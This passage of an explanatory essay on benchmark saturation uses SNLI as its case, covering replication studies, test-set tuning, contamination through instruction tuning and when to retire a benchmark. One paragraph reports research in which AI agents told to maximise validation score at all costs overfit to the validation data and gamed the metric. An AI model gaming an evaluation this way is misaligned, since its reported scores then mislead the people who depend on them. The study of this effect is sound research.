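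Much of the ImageNet drop later turned out to come from the replication itself. In both versions, the researchers chose images partly by how often people agreed that the image matched its label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that noise in these agreement rates had biased the comparison. After they remeasured the rates and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

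The closest language counterpart is SQuAD, the question-answering benchmark. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) wrote new questions on Wikipedia articles by the original procedure and ran more than 100 submitted models on them. Scores changed by an average of 1.5 points out of 100, with no sign that later models had overfitted. The result also held for SQuAD's development set, whose answers, like SNLI's, have always been public.

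Changing the source of the text lowered scores much more than years of repeated testing did. Models lost 3.8 points on average on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. Miller and colleagues answered a sample of the questions themselves and lost at most 3.0 points on any of these sources. SNLI's photo captions are a narrower source than Wikipedia, so a high SNLI score probably exaggerates general ability more because of its source material than because of repeated testing. A rebuilt SNLI test set would settle this, but a published one is hard to find.

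### Small effects and close rankings

Even a small effect from tuning on test data can decide a record when the best models have nearly equal scores. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured this effect by deliberately breaking the rule against such tuning. They trained 36,000 models with varying hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training. In each run they picked the best of 30 configurations twice, once by its score on a separate validation set and once by its score on the test set.

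One of the five benchmarks was RTE, an older entailment dataset included in GLUE. Choosing by test score raised accuracy on RTE by 1.3 to 2.8 points, depending on the model. Doing this for all eight models left their ranking unchanged, but doing it for only one made the comparison unfair, and five of the eight could overtake a rival this way.

RTE is small, with 2,767 pairs across training, validation and test, and lucky choices matter less on larger test sets. On CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 images in all, they added at most 0.2 points. The gain on SNLI would probably fall between those on RTE and CIFAR-10, closer to CIFAR-10's. That is far too little to explain the 15-point rise since 2015, but it is about as large as the 0.3-point gap between two of the 2019 record holders. Repeated testing may therefore have affected who held the SNLI record without much affecting the record score.

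A mathematical argument helps to explain why the effect is usually small. What matters is how many different final models the test feedback could have led to. If that number is N and the test has n items, then with probability 1 − δ the test score differs from the true accuracy by at most

√(ln(2N ÷ δ) ÷ 2n)

N appears only inside a logarithm, so it can grow very large before the bound becomes useless. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applies this to a test that tells researchers only whether each new model beats the previous best. With 50 attempts, there are about 14 million possible histories of the first seven improvements. On a test of SNLI's size, with a 5% risk split across those seven improvements, the bound grows from 1.7 points for the first to only 3.4 points for the seventh.

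Bertran and colleagues then tested whether real research strategies are this simple. They had AI agents search for good models on eight datasets, compressed each agent's winning strategy into a prompt of 32 tokens, and gave it to a new agent with no access to the validation data. The new agents largely matched the original agents' results. A 32-token prompt can hold little information about individual test items.

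This reassurance depends on the researcher's goal. When the agents could read the validation data and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs, their validation score was more than 10% better than their score on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Studies of human researchers in the 2010s may therefore be a poor guide to benchmarks that AI agents optimise directly.

### Benchmarks inside the training data

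A model can also be exposed to a benchmark before being tested on it, which is called contamination. The one direct check for SNLI found that contamination had almost no effect on scores, but it covered only models trained for the check. The risk grows as more benchmark text reaches developers. Akhtar and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples.

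Developers also train models on SNLI deliberately through instruction tuning, which trains a language model on many tasks phrased as instructions. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes how researchers at Google built FLAN, an early instruction-tuned model. They took 62 public datasets, including SNLI, and wrote ten templates for each. An inference template might give the premise and ask whether the hypothesis follows from it. They phrased each training example using one of its dataset's templates, chosen at random.

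To keep this from spoiling their own tests, the FLAN researchers measured inference with a version of the model trained only on other types of task, leaving out all the inference datasets. Flan-UL2 and other later models were trained on the full collection, including SNLI. Flan-UL2 scored much higher on the disputed SNLI pairs than Llama 3.1, a base model without instruction tuning, and part of that lead may come from its training on SNLI.

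Training on SNLI's training pairs teaches a model the one-photo rule and the phrasing that gives labels away. It is not contamination in the strict sense, because it does not reveal the answers to the test pairs. A "zero-shot" SNLI score from such a model therefore falls somewhere between a prompted score and a fine-tuned one. Commercial developers rarely publish their instruction data, so outsiders usually cannot tell which kind of score they are looking at.

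### Uses for a saturated dataset

SNLI's half a million labelled pairs are still useful for training, even though scores on it no longer separate the best models. FLAN includes SNLI in its training data. EFL, another example, turns tasks such as sorting film reviews into inference, so it needs only a few labelled reviews.

A fact-checking program can similarly treat the source text as the premise and each claim in a summary as a hypothesis, then flag every claim that the source does not entail. However, SNLI's one-photo rule teaches models to call unrelated sentences contradictions. This does no harm if the program only checks whether the source supports a claim, since neutral and contradiction both mean it does not, but a program that reports contradictions separately would raise false alarms. SNLI's captions are also much shorter than most source documents, which is a reason to train on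 MultiNLI as well.

A worn-out benchmark can also be better than a new one for controlled experiments. Researchers already know SNLI's faults in detail, including which test hypotheses give away their labels, and how 100 people labelled each disputed pair. RoBERTa made few errors on the original captions, so when it does much worse on captions with slang, emoji and fillers, the change to the text is the obvious cause. Researchers who study methods use old datasets for the same reason. Fregonara and colleagues needed 36,000 trained models, and Bertran and colleagues included CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SST-2, an old sentiment test.

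A saturated benchmark can still detect when a model gets worse, so developers can use SNLI as a regression test, which checks that an update has not broken something that used to work. For a model at about 93% accuracy, SNLI's test set has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a one-point drop, and comparing the two versions' answers pair by pair can detect smaller drops. This is useful because updates can make models worse at inference. GPT-4's June 2023 version did much worse than its March version on simple inferences with a neutral label, apparently because it had started to answer "entailment" more often.

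### When to retire a benchmark

Ott and colleagues warn that a saturated benchmark can become misleading if researchers keep competing on it, because further gains increasingly come from fitting its peculiarities. Akhtar and colleagues therefore recommend that benchmark makers decide in advance to revise, expand or retire a benchmark once the top models become statistically indistinguishable.

Plateaus are often temporary. In Ott and colleagues' survey, 241 of the 619 curves that stayed nearly flat for a long stretch later jumped. A strict retirement rule could have removed those benchmarks just before they became informative again. Removing benchmarks based on the saturation index would make this mistake with LiveBench, whose scores have stagnated well below perfect.

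A safer rule would also require scores to be near a ceiling estimated from the labels. By that standard, SNLI was a borderline case in 2021, with scores about three points below the ceiling. A retired benchmark can leave the leaderboards and still be used as a regression test.

Rules of this kind matter most where people cannot easily drop a benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues point out that governments now use benchmarks in regulation, and that a fixed list of benchmarks in a law can go out of date faster than legislators can change it. They suggest a live index that tracks saturation, but the index would depend on the quality of the leaderboards.

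### Larger tests and fresh questions

Akhtar and colleagues also recommend larger tests, which help when noise hides real differences between models, as with the 500 problems of MATH-500. For SNLI the benefit would be small. Reliably detecting the 0.3-point difference between the two 2019 record holders would take about 130,000 test pairs if the models' mistakes were unrelated, or 44,000 if exactly one model was right on only 5% of the pairs. Either test would be affordable at roughly 50 cents per pair. But more pairs of the same kind would have the same doubtful labels and the same clues in the hypotheses, so a larger test would make the scores more precise without fixing either problem.

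Ott and colleagues prefer benchmarks that cover several different tasks. They compared 20 heavily used datasets with 20 little-used ones, and found that the popular ones had more parts and were more likely to have their own leaderboard. But a popular benchmark does not necessarily stay useful for long. GLUE and SuperGLUE each combined several tasks, yet both stopped separating the best models sooner than SNLI did.

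New questions protect a benchmark against exposure, whether they come from people trying to fool a model, as on Dynabench, or from regular updates, as on LiveBench. But they don't stop models from reaching similar scores. LiveBench has a very high saturation index despite its updates, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that also changes over time, has an index of 0.77.

Fresh questions also make scores hard to compare over time. Recht and colleagues followed the original ImageNet procedure closely and still produced a test on which models scored 11 to 14 points lower. Running the old models on the new questions makes the scores comparable again, and Dynabench can do this because developers upload the models themselves.
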